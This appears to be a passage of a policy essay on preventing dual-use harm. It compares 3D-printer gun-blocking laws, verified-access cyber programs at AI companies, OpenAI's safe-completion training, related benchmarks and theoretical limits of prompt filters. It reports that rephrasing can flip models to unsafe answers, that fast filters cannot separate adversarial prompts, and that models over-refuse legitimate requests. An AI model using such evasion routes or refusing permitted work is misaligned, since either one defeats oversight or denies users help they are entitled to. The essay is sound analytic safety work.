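Adafruit argues that software can't reliably identify a gun from geometry alone. A gun part may resemble a pipe, a bracket, a wheelchair part or a prosthetic. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes Adafruit's Phillip Torrone, who expects "enormous false positive and false negative rates". Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hanger, for example, resembles a part for turning a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun.

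Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, goes further and says that reliable detection is impossible. His example is a model of a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a pistol. If the software lets drills through, he argues, gun designers will make guns that look like drills. His claim is too strong to cover every design, since Columbia University's detectors could recognise altered copies of a known part. Torrone's claim about error rates is easier to defend, because even a small false-positive rate would stop many harmless prints when almost nobody is printing a gun.

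The argument combines two different problems: whether a shape reveals what an object does, and whether it reveals what the maker wants it for. California can mostly ignore the second because it bans unlicensed gun printing whatever the purpose, but purpose still matters for the exceptions. A film studio may print a realistic replica gun, and its file can look much like the file for a real one. The enacted law deals with this by exempting printers used exclusively for entertainment props, so the software never has to tell a prop maker from a gun maker. EFF complained about a similar exception in an earlier draft. That exception helped large studios but left out independent film-makers and people who make costumes at home, who use the same printers as everyone else, often for other things as well.

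In the US, this argument is also a legal one, because if a design file is speech, the First Amendment limits how the government can restrict it. NRA-ILA (2026) accused New York's governor of trying to punish "technology, ideas, plans", partly because her proposal made it a crime to possess or share files for printed guns without a licence. But a printer that won't print a file is different from a ban on sharing it, because the printer's owner can still read the file, publish it and argue about it.

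US courts have recently become less receptive to the claim that gun files are speech. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a federal appeals court held in 2026 that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but that because code is inherently functional, anyone claiming protection must show that theirs is expressive. A federal court in Florida then applied the same reasoning in a case about California's existing law and found too little evidence that the gun code was expressive. Neither ruling concerned a printer that refuses to print. The committee also said that forcing manufacturers to install particular software might count as compelled speech, but left the question open.

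The argument is stronger for text than for shapes. EFF compares print blocking to a law that makes HP stop its customers from printing harmful messages or recipes. AI companies already do something similar when their models refuse to write dangerous instructions, though by choice and on their own servers. California can ban unlicensed printing of gun frames, but much of the text that could help a poisoner also has lawful uses, so software that reads only the words has to guess how they will be used. Its accuracy has to be tested, and it varies a good deal between subjects.

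### New targets and private files

Once a printer has a scanner, someone can give it a new list of things to look for. EFF imagines Nintendo blocking a Pikachu toy, John Deere blocking a replacement tractor part, or a government blocking symbols it considers extreme. The manufacturer would only need to add files to a library that the printer already checks, without changing the hardware or writing a new detector. Gun blocking requires regular updates to that library anyway.

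The same argument decided much of the dispute over scanning phones for child abuse images. In 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos on an iPhone against a list of known abuse images before the phone uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper that Schneier wrote with other security researchers, replied that once such a scanner is on the phone, only policy keeps it from searching for other material that governments want to find. Apple had tried to prevent this by listing an image only if child-safety organisations under at least two governments had supplied it, so that no single government could add a political cartoon. The researchers were not persuaded, because Apple could change that rule and governments could press it to do so.

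Apple abandoned its plan to scan users' photos for child abuse images in 2022, and a year later it gave a reason much like its critics', that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued instead in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that scanning on the device could be safe in many situations, for instance if child-protection groups rather than governments controlled the list of images to detect. The two sides disagree partly about engineering, but mostly about how far to trust institutions to keep a promise under pressure.

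The historical evidence that companies repurpose locks is stronger than the evidence that governments do. Congress passed the DMCA to protect films, music and software from copying. The printer company Lexmark then used it against a supplier of chips for refilled toner cartridges, although a federal appeals court ruled against Lexmark in 2004. EFF says manufacturers have since used the law to gain leverage over their customers. Toy companies and parts suppliers might similarly ask for additions to a gun scanner long before any government does.

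Banknote detection has never become a general filter on images, which is evidence against the concern that detectors will be given new targets. One reason may be that it looks for marks that central banks put in their own notes, so it can't detect a political leaflet unless the leaflet carries those marks. A program that compares any shape with any library can be given new targets by changing the library. The risk of new targets therefore depends more on the type of detector than on whether a product contains one.

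The new laws provide some protection against the state expanding what printers must block. New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) sets out part of New York's law, which authorises the state to keep a library of files for guns and illegal gun parts. California's law also defines its target as guns and machine-gun conversion devices. Either state would need a new law to make manufacturers block toys or whistles. A manufacturer could still add its own targets, as it can today, and the mandate would make this cheaper because the scanner would already be in place.

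Outsiders would also have difficulty finding out what was on the list. New York restricts access to its library to manufacturers, software vendors and certain experts, and bars them from publishing the contents, with good reason, since a public library of gun files would help people print guns. Lists of child abuse images have to stay secret for a similar reason. But a hobbyist whose harmless part is refused can't check whether the printer blocked it because it resembles a gun or because somebody added it to the list for another purpose. States could borrow Apple's safeguard and block a design only if two independent libraries contain it, or let an outside auditor inspect the whole list.

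Privacy is a separate problem with an easier solution. If the check runs on a remote server, as EFF expects for many printers, a business could expose a prototype to the printer company, to a government or, after a data breach, to everyone. A scan on the owner's computer needn't send files anywhere. EFF argues that this software would still have to connect to the internet for updates, but downloading a new list of guns doesn't require uploading anyone's designs. The concern is still reasonable, because California's law has no rule about where the scan must run or what a manufacturer may keep. The state could remove most of this objection by requiring local scanning and forbidding manufacturers to collect the files.

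### Punishing acts instead of tools

Torrone proposes prosecuting people who make illegal things and leaving everyone else's tools alone. He points out that nobody requires a table saw to scan wood for weapon shapes, or a lathe to get approval before it turns metal. Adafruit wants enforcement to focus on intentional illegal manufacture, with warnings at the point of sale instead of file scanning. EFF adds that anyone who illegally prints a gun in New York already faces charges.

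The argument is appealing because a court has far more evidence than a printer's software does. Prosecutors can use messages, sales records and the finished gun, and the accused can answer. The software has only the design file, and it must allow or refuse the print before anyone has done anything wrong. One Washington State gun maker's crime was what he did with ordinary tools. He owned a drill press, milling tools and a 3D printer, all legally obtained, according to a federal prosecutor cited by 3D Printing Industry.

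But many laws already restrict tools as well as harmful acts. US law requires sellers of pill presses to report sales to the Drug Enforcement Administration, because drug dealers use the machines to make counterfeit tablets. California bars companies from marketing 3D printers or computer-controlled milling machines in ways that knowingly or recklessly encourage illegal gunmaking. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, if a company aims its sales at people who want to make guns and doesn't verify that the buyer may lawfully do so, the law presumes a violation unless the company can show otherwise.

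Still, these laws differ from print blocking because they regulate who sells a machine, how, and to whom. Once sold, a pill press presses whatever powder its owner puts in. Print blocking makes the machine itself allow or refuse each use, and the committee's analysis acknowledged that a limiting device on machines with so many other uses "is a new step". Torrone's examples of saws and lathes support this narrower point well.

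Punishment also has limits that he doesn't address. It deters people only if they expect to get caught, and home printing happens in private. It also comes too late to help the victims of a shooting or a biological weapon. The case for leaving tools alone is therefore strongest where police can find offenders fairly often and the worst outcome is limited, and weakest where one undetected act could kill thousands of people, so a single rule for printers and AI models would be wrong for at least one of them.

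Controlling one tool is also odd when others do the same job. New York at least tries to be consistent by defining 3D printers to include machines that cut a shape out of solid material. This answers the objection that a gun maker could use a mill instead, but it extends the check to expensive industrial equipment. EFF called this "particularly absurd" when the measure was still a bill.

### Mandates that supporters expect to fail

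The Association of 3D Printing, an industry group, supports the laws in New York and California, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and that it was "more of a political statement than anything else". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere.

His prediction is about criminals who make an effort, so a check could still stop casual users even if he is right. But his support shows that endorsements are poor evidence that a mandate will work. A trade group can back such a law to show concern about gun crime, and it risks little if the requirement is years away and may never take effect. Legislators have a similar incentive, since they get credit when the bill passes and may have left office before anyone can measure the results.

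An early draft of California's bill required algorithms to "effectively prevent" a technically skilled user from evading them. A later draft required only that they substantially reduce the likelihood of foreseeable attempts, and EFF said the bill had dropped the pretence that it would work. That criticism is a little unfair, because no detector could have met the first standard, and a supporter of partial barriers would have chosen the second from the start.

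The final amendments better support the charge that the law is symbolic. Morales (2026) reports in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that the mandate now depends on a standard that nobody has written. ASTM International, a private standards body, would have to publish it, and California's Department of Justice would have to find that it shows blocking to be feasible. The department would then have up to two years to issue its rules, and the sales ban would start a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking. Stevenson calls the law "effectively neutered" because he is sure that no such standard will ever appear, while legislators can still say that they acted. He may be too confident, since a standards committee doesn't have to solve the whole problem, and a modest standard for recognising known designs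 might be enough.

New York's law, signed in May 2026, also lets a working group suspend the blocking requirement by reporting that blocking isn't feasible. The suspension lasts until the group reverses that finding. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* concludes from the law's deadlines that nothing will take effect until about 2029, if at all.

Doctorow thought that even a law that never takes effect could do harm. Under what he called the security syllogism, legislators who have taken some action can treat the problem as dealt with, whether or not the action works. When the measure fails, its supporters can say the rules didn't go far enough and ask for stricter ones. For printers, those could include the locked firmware and criminal penalties that California has just removed. A feasibility test makes this less likely if the state accepts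 a negative result, but more likely if officials treat each negative result as a reason to repeat the test.

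## The case for checking the user or limiting the answer

AI companies largely accept that a request on its own is ambiguous, but they don't conclude that software should answer everything. Verified access adds evidence about the person, while safe completion limits what the answer would enable, whoever is asking. Companies can combine the two, since each addresses something different that a request doesn't reveal.

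### How companies verify security workers

Companies have developed verified access furthest in computer security, where defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. A security team may write a program that exploits a flaw in its employer's software to prove that the flaw is real, and a criminal may write the same program to break in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this overlap as the reason the company's generally available models block most security work. Anyone can still ask Claude to review code or fix known flaws, but people whose work goes further have to apply for access.

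Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, now runs under the name Daybreak and has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits and other attack tools |
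| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, testing repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised assessments, controlled research on flaws |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence of competence. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation, while a company's own team must document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government review applications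 for Specialized Access together.

OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at sign-in.

For someone working alone, approval makes more difference at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Every Anthropic tier relaxes the security filters on the company's most capable models, including Claude Mythos. OpenAI reduces refusals for individual Blue users on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. Red organisations get reduced refusals on both Astra models too, and access to a specialised security model. OpenAI's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval.

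Neither programme removes every limit. Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), extortion, election interference, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent, and it keeps its biology filters in place. OpenAI forbids testing systems without permission, and its models may still refuse requests that look offensive or too ambiguous. Anthropic also keeps users' data by default to look for misuse after approval. These checks matter because each company approves users before seeing the requests they will make.

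### Identity is not purpose

A passport shows who someone is, and their job may show why they need a security tool, but neither shows what they will do with it. A tester with permission to attack one company's network could use the same model against another's. Anthropic asks testing teams to confirm that their tests are authorised, but they confirm this for their practice as a whole, not for each request.

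Verification can still lower the base rate of misuse among the people who get fuller access. Let $\pi$ be the share of applicants who intend harm, $v_h$ the chance that such a person gets approved, and $v_l$ the chance that a legitimate applicant does. The share $\pi'$ of approved users who intend harm then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{v_h}{v_l}$$

In an invented example, 10,000 people apply for access to an unlocked model, and 100 of them intend harm. The company approves 90% of the legitimate applicants and 20% of the harmful ones, so 8,910 defenders and 20 misusers get access. The share of misusers falls from 1% of applicants to about 0.22% of those approved. Compared with unlocking the model for every applicant, verification denies it to 80 misusers but also to 990 legitimate people. It still gives 20 misusers a better tool than they would have if the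 company unlocked it for nobody. Whether verification is worthwhile depends on how much the 8,910 defenders accomplish with the model and how much damage the 20 misusers can do.

The benefit disappears if misusers pass the check as easily as everyone else. A spy with a real job at a real security firm would pass, but a teenager who wants to try out an attack probably wouldn't meet the requirements for Red Team Access.

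Verification may also deter people whose intentions nobody can detect. Someone who has shown a passport knows that the company can connect later misuse to a name, and that police might obtain the records. This makes the threat of punishment more credible than it is for someone who prints a gun in private. It works only if the name on the account belongs to the person using it.

Stolen credentials are a serious weakness because an approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI requires a security key whose secret nobody can copy to another device. Anthropic makes organisations in its Defense Access tier replace their API keys (the codes that let programs use an account) at least every seven days, and it will stop accepting API keys in that tier from 15 December 2026. Red Team Access already requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

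These measures make theft harder, but they can't stop a legitimate user from lending or reselling access, or an employee of an approved company from misusing it. Anthropic's rules are stricter for the more dangerous tiers, where an organisation can add only members of the team it named. But on a Team plan with Defense Access, every user in the organisation gets the relaxed filters, whether or not they work in security.

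*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy paper that proposes giving defenders earlier or fuller access to AI, suggests granting access only until a job is complete, such as finding and repairing flaws in one piece of software. For higher-risk models, it suggests secured terminals inside controlled facilities. Tying permission to a job comes closer to checking the user's purpose than tying it to a person does. But it takes more work to administer, and few small teams could travel to a controlled facility every time they wanted to test a program.

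### People who can't prove who they are

Verification can work smoothly for someone with an established career. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped partway through a session with a German technology blogger, and a weaker model took over. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) describes applying for verification and unlocking the model for security work on the same day.

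Neither company lets individuals, including independent researchers with good records, apply for the tiers that cover offensive work. A small testing firm can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access without a formal accreditation, but it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. These requirements are reasonable ways to tell a real business from a front, but they also exclude new businesses run by highly skilled people.

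Students are in a similar position. Anthropic accepts universities as organisations, so a student may get access through a course or laboratory. A student learning alone has to pay for a plan and describe security work they may not be doing yet. OpenAI turns away anyone under 18, although some people begin learning computer security well before that age.

In poorer countries, a subscription and a security key cost more relative to local incomes, and fewer researchers may hold the certifications that reviewers recognise. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists other reasons an organisation may not qualify, including the local legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the technology or forces the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military,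 intelligence or police customers. Each criterion addresses a real danger, but researchers can't change their country's laws, and hospitals in that country need protection from hackers as much as hospitals elsewhere.

Honest applicants can also be rejected without explanation. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes applying as an individual. The researcher passed the identity check, but OpenAI still rejected the application, and its support staff said they could do nothing. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. One post can't show how often this happens, but OpenAI confirms that its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. It also admits that an error in its verification process led it to remove access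 from some Blue users, who then had to reapply.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the wider result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A company can reasonably refuse to give a powerful attack tool to a stranger, but refusing without giving reasons or allowing an independent appeal is harder to justify when the tool affects who can defend themselves. Verified access therefore suits established organisations much better than individuals, and a company that relies on it still needs to offer everyone else something useful.

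### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Safe completion is meant for that larger group because it requires no proof of identity. A model that can only comply or refuse has to infer the user's intent, and small changes in wording can change what it infers. OpenAI demonstrated this by giving o3, an earlier model, two versions of its question about igniting fireworks, both asking for the same electrical values. The model supplied them when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the request began by asking how to light the material at a distance.

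OpenAI changed the training in two stages. It first gave the model examples of good answers, written by a model that had the safety policy in front of it. The examples used three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless question, a high-level answer to a restricted one, and a refusal with a short reason and an alternative. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and received a reward for each. Two scores between 0 and 1 determined the reward, one for helpfulness ($h$) and one for safety ($s$):

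$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that answers part of the question might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore gets a higher reward for a useful, safe answer than for a bare refusal, which would have been enough under a refuse-or-comply rule. An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or serves the user's broader goals, for instance by suggesting a safer route.

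The formula can reward a slightly unsafe answer more than a safe one. If a more detailed answer scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, its reward of 0.7 would exceed the safe overview's 0.6. The method's effectiveness therefore depends on how steeply the safety score falls as an answer approaches dangerous detail.

OpenAI also changed what counts as unsafe. Its earlier policy on crime was based on whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing. The new one is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving step-by-step guidance or helping to fix a failed attempt. The model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not specific instructions. Stated intent can still make the model stricter. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others. A user who hides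 the same intent gets whatever the model would tell anyone.

### A question about storing medicine

Someone might ask how to store a parent's insulin and how to tell whether it has spoiled. Such questions are common. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that nutrition, drugs and medicines were the most prominent themes in the health questions people asked chatbots.

A refusal would give the carer no help and might suggest that the question was improper. A general answer would advise keeping insulin away from heat, following the leaflet and asking a pharmacist. That is correct, but it may not help someone deciding whether to use a pen left on the kitchen table overnight. A full answer would explain that unopened insulin belongs in a fridge at 2–8 °C, and that a pen in use can usually stay at room temperature for about four weeks, depending on the product. It would also explain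 that insulin should not be used if it has frozen, or if it should be clear but looks cloudy.

The full answer also reveals that heat and frost ruin insulin, which a malicious person could use to spoil a patient's supply. But the same facts are in the leaflet that comes with the medicine, so withholding them would protect almost nobody. All three responses are safe, and only the full one is very helpful. The training reward therefore favours the full answer, whereas a filter that reacts to sensitive topics might let the model give only the general one.

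But if the user asks how to spoil someone else's insulin without that person noticing, the model should refuse, although it could still explain how to check whether a supply is safe to use. Most requests fall between these two cases, because they state no purpose and involve some detail that could help either kind of user.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested safe completion on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5, which differed in many respects, so any improvement could have causes other than safe completion. The researchers used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Another AI model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and scored the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

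In the controlled pair, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and hardly changed the safety of answers to benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 improved on o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. The controlled result is smaller but more convincing, because it isolates the change in training.

Unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This matters because no method prevents every unsafe answer, and a vague one helps a would-be attacker less than a complete protocol does.

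Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point in the controlled pair. The scale partly explains this, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice can score 2. The gain shows that the model gave better explanations, but it doesn't mean that people with malicious requests got what they wanted.

Human reviewers, who worked without OpenAI's policy, gave more independent support for safe completion. In the controlled test, on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. They still judged about one in ten of the safe-completion model's answers unsafe, which is a high rate if the subject is a weapon.

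Other researchers have since modified safe completion or tested it elsewhere. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and offering safer alternatives. This design is more cautious but gives up the partial answers that make safe completion useful for dual-use questions.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, in groups of three that asked for the same task with proteins of different risk. On the riskiest prompts, nine of 18 leading models hedged but still gave some help. Counting refusals would miss this pattern, and a warning doesn't make the information after it any safer. But the prompts described legitimate research, so some of that help may have been appropriate.

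Results for images look much worse. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 models on describing pictures that contained written requests for harmful help. It counted a response as correct if the model described the picture and warned about the text without repeating its harmful details. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this 12.9% of the time, and the larger GPT-5 only 2.2%. The standard is demanding, since a model can fail by reading out a question about bombs, which doesn't teach anyone to build one. The result is better evidence that models apply safe completion inconsistently than that their answers were dangerous.

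### OpenSafeIntent: one task, three purposes

Most of these tests can't show whether a model responds to purpose or to something else, such as alarming words. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) addresses this by including a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of each task. A set about insulin might contain the carer's question, the same question with no reason given, and one from someone who wants to spoil another person's supply. Each set also has four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt, for a total of 805 prompts in 115 sets.

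GPT-5.4 generated the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. The prompts covered seven kinds of harm, including hacking, fraud and dangerous substances, and six kinds of task, such as explanation and troubleshooting. Four computer science students then reviewed every set. They agreed that each set kept to one topic and accepted 97.8% of the dual-use prompts as ambiguous.

The researchers tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. For each answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a safety score $S$ of 0 or 1 and a helpfulness score, which the researchers rescaled to $H$ between 0 and 1. An answer's utility is $S \times H$, so an unsafe answer counts for nothing however helpful it is. For $N$ sets with benign ($b$), dual-use ($d$) and malicious ($m$) versions, the two main safety measures are

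$$\text{mean safety} = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(S_i^b+S_i^d+S_i^m\right) \qquad \text{triplet safety} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i^b\,S_i^d\,S_i^m$$

Triplet safety counts a task as safe only if the model answers all three versions safely. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 prompts in each version, so its mean safety is 80%. If it fails on the same 20 tasks in every version, its triplet safety is also 80%, but if it fails on different tasks in each version, its triplet safety is 40%. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety, so its behaviour was more consistent.

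Utility could be much better. The worst-case column below averages the lower of the benign and dual-use scores from each set.

| Model | Dual-use utility | Worst-case utility | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
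| Qwen3 4B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Mean utility includes malicious prompts, where a model can't safely help much, so even an ideal model would score below 1. The dual-use scores are more informative. When a model safely answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task, its utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use one. Most of the loss came from unsafe answers, not excessive caution.

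General answers are the central compromise in safe completion. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave, but outright refusals were too rare to analyse.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the question | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

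High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. The researchers think a high-level answer can expose a weak point or a strategy without giving any steps. That is plausible for a question about how a fraud works, because the idea is most of what a beginner lacks. But the models chose which kind of answer to give and may have saved high-level answers for the riskiest questions, so making an answer more general may still reduce its danger. The comparison does show that a high-level answer can be unsafe even if it leaves out instructions.

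Concrete answers to a safer question did much better. If a user asks an ambiguous question about getting into a locked account, a model might explain how owners recover their accounts through the provider. This gives an owner detailed help but is of little use to an intruder. Part of the advantage comes from how the group is defined, since it includes only answers in which the model changed the question to a safer one.

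The researchers also compared five wordings of each dual-use prompt. On average, models answered all five safely in 53% of sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In 25%, safety depended on the wording, so someone who received a safe answer could sometimes get an unsafe one by asking again in different words, without any special skill.

To find out why models gave unsafe answers, the researchers showed each model the same prompts again and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, often identified the need for limits but had not applied them when answering. A separate filter that checks the finished answer might catch some of these failures.

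Human ratings suggest that the true rate of unsafe answers may be higher than reported. The students rated one Llama model's answers to 120 prompts. For dual-use prompts, the automatic grader's harm scores averaged 0.71 points lower than the students' on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded its own answers, so small differences between models deserve little weight. The benchmark uses artificial prompts and single exchanges, whereas a real user can follow a general answer with a more specific question.

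### When the useful detail is the dangerous detail

Safe completion works only if some level of detail helps legitimate users without giving too much to harmful ones. Let $d$ be the level of detail, $H(d)$ the help it gives a legitimate user, and $R(d)$ the harm it could enable. A company that wants at least $h_{\min}$ of help and accepts at most $r_{\max}$ of risk needs a $d$ for which

$$H(d) \ge h_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad R(d) \le r_{\max}$$

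Software can answer a question about insulin storage in full because the risk stays low at every level of detail. For car theft, an overview can help owners protect their cars while leaving out the method for a particular lock. But someone who has to prove that a software flaw is exploitable needs a working program, which would be just as useful to an attacker. Leaving out enough to reduce that risk would also make the program useless to the defender.

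The same problem arises when software uses the answer directly. Weidener and colleagues point out that in an automated chain of protein-design steps, a refusal at any step ends the whole process. A general answer would also end it if the next program needed an exact sequence. Even in OpenAI's fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld the electrical values the user had requested. It offered a list of questions for a supplier, which amounts to a refusal unless the user has a supplier to ask.

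In such cases a company can refuse everyone, help everyone, or accept a higher $r_{\max}$ for people it has verified. The third option is often the best, because a defender with a good reason can get the complete answer while the public gets a partial one. But it leaves out people with equally good reasons and weaker proof. An independent researcher who needs to develop exploits can't apply for the Anthropic tier that covers that work, and a general answer won't meet that need.

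## Whether harmful purpose can be recognised

Verified access and safe completion are ways to handle requests whose purpose is unclear. Companies would need neither if software could recognise the purpose. Opinions on what software can recognise differ widely even for gun parts, where Physna calls shape matching mature and Stevenson calls reliable detection impossible. Logic settles part of this disagreement, and the rest depends on what the software has to recognise.

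### Two people, one request

Suppose a chemistry teacher and a would-be poisoner send identical messages asking which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas. A filter that reads only the text, and always gives the same result for the same text, must either refuse both people or help both. A larger model or better training data may change which of these happens, but no improvement can make the filter treat the two people differently. If the decision is partly random, both people still face the same chance of refusal.

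The most that a filter can learn from the text is $p(x)$, the share of people sending $x$ who intend harm. In an invented example, 10,000 people send the question about gases in a year, and five of them plan to poison someone, so $p(x)$ is 0.05%. Helping everyone produces five errors and refusing everyone produces 9,995. Across all texts, the smallest share of requests that any text-only filter can get wrong is

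$$E_{\min}=\sum_x q(x)\,\min\{p(x),\,1-p(x)\}$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of all requests that have the text $x$. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. It counts both kinds of error equally, which a company may not want to do. If helping one poisoner is more than 1,999 times as bad as refusing one teacher, the company should refuse everyone. But then it has made a decision about costs, and the filter still hasn't recognised anyone's purpose.

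The difficulty arises only where misusers and legitimate users submit the same text or files. For example, a film studio and a gun maker may send a printer the same file. How often this happens is an empirical question. Someone who asks how to spoil a relative's insulin without being noticed has revealed the purpose, so $p(x)$ is close to 1 and the unavoidable error is close to zero.

Even software that could recognise every user's purpose would miss some misuse, because a person may ask out of curiosity and form a harmful plan only months later.

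### What context adds and what it costs

A detector can separate the teacher from the poisoner if it knows something besides the text. Let $c$ be a piece of context, such as an earlier question from the same account. Bayes' rule shows how much it changes the odds that a person is harmful ($h$) rather than legitimate ($l$):

$$\frac{P(h\mid x,c)}{P(l\mid x,c)}=\frac{P(h\mid x)}{P(l\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P(c\mid x,h)}{P(c\mid x,l)}$$

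In the example the odds start at 5 to 9,995, or 1 to 1,999. Suppose the account had also asked how long the gas takes to kill, and that poisoners are 100 times as likely to ask this as other people who send the first question. The odds rise to 100 to 1,999, which is still a probability of only about 5%. A second clue of the same strength, unrelated to the first, would raise it to about 83%. Context can therefore reveal a harmful purpose when the text of a question can't, but a lot of context is needed when misuse is rare. Clues also tend to occur together for innocent reasons. A crime novelist, for example, may supply all of them while researching a book.

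An account's history is the easiest context for an AI company to get, but to use it the company has to keep and analyse the conversations of the 9,995 innocent people as well as those of the other five. A new account has no history, so the company must either trust newcomers or treat them all with suspicion. Identity checks, as in verified access, mostly act before a request arrives, by changing the odds that the person sending it means harm.

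The most convincing evidence of a harmful purpose is what a person does after getting an answer, such as using a security tool on a network without permission. By then the company can close the account or alert the police, but it can't take the answer back. It also can't see most of what people do with its answers.

A reason that the user types into the request, such as "I am a teacher", is part of $x$ and so is not context in this sense. A poisoner can also claim to be a teacher, which makes the claim useful evidence only as long as misusers don't bother to lie.

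### When the difference exists but takes too long to find

The identical-request argument holds however powerful the filter is. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a different obstacle, in which a dangerous request differs from a harmless one but the filter can't find the difference in the time it has. The paper defines harm by what the model produces, so its results are about dangerous requests and answers rather than the user's purpose.

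The set-up has three parts. The first is a powerful language model that produces harmful outputs for at least some prompts. The second is a program that stands in for ordinary users and generates a large variety of innocent prompts. The third is a filter that passes or rejects each prompt before it reaches the model. The filter's designers may train it on real data and query the model while they do so, but in use the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. It also has to let nearly all the innocent prompts through, because otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

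Theorem 1 concerns filters that run much faster than the model. Whatever the innocent prompts are like, provided they vary enough, Ball and colleagues prove that there is an altered model, and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, such that no fast filter can tell those prompts from the innocent ones. In the terms used for other detectors, with adversarial prompts as the harmful class,

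$$\text{sensitivity}\le\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

where $\delta$ is very small. A filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts would catch barely more than 1% of the adversarial ones, so its flags would carry almost no information.

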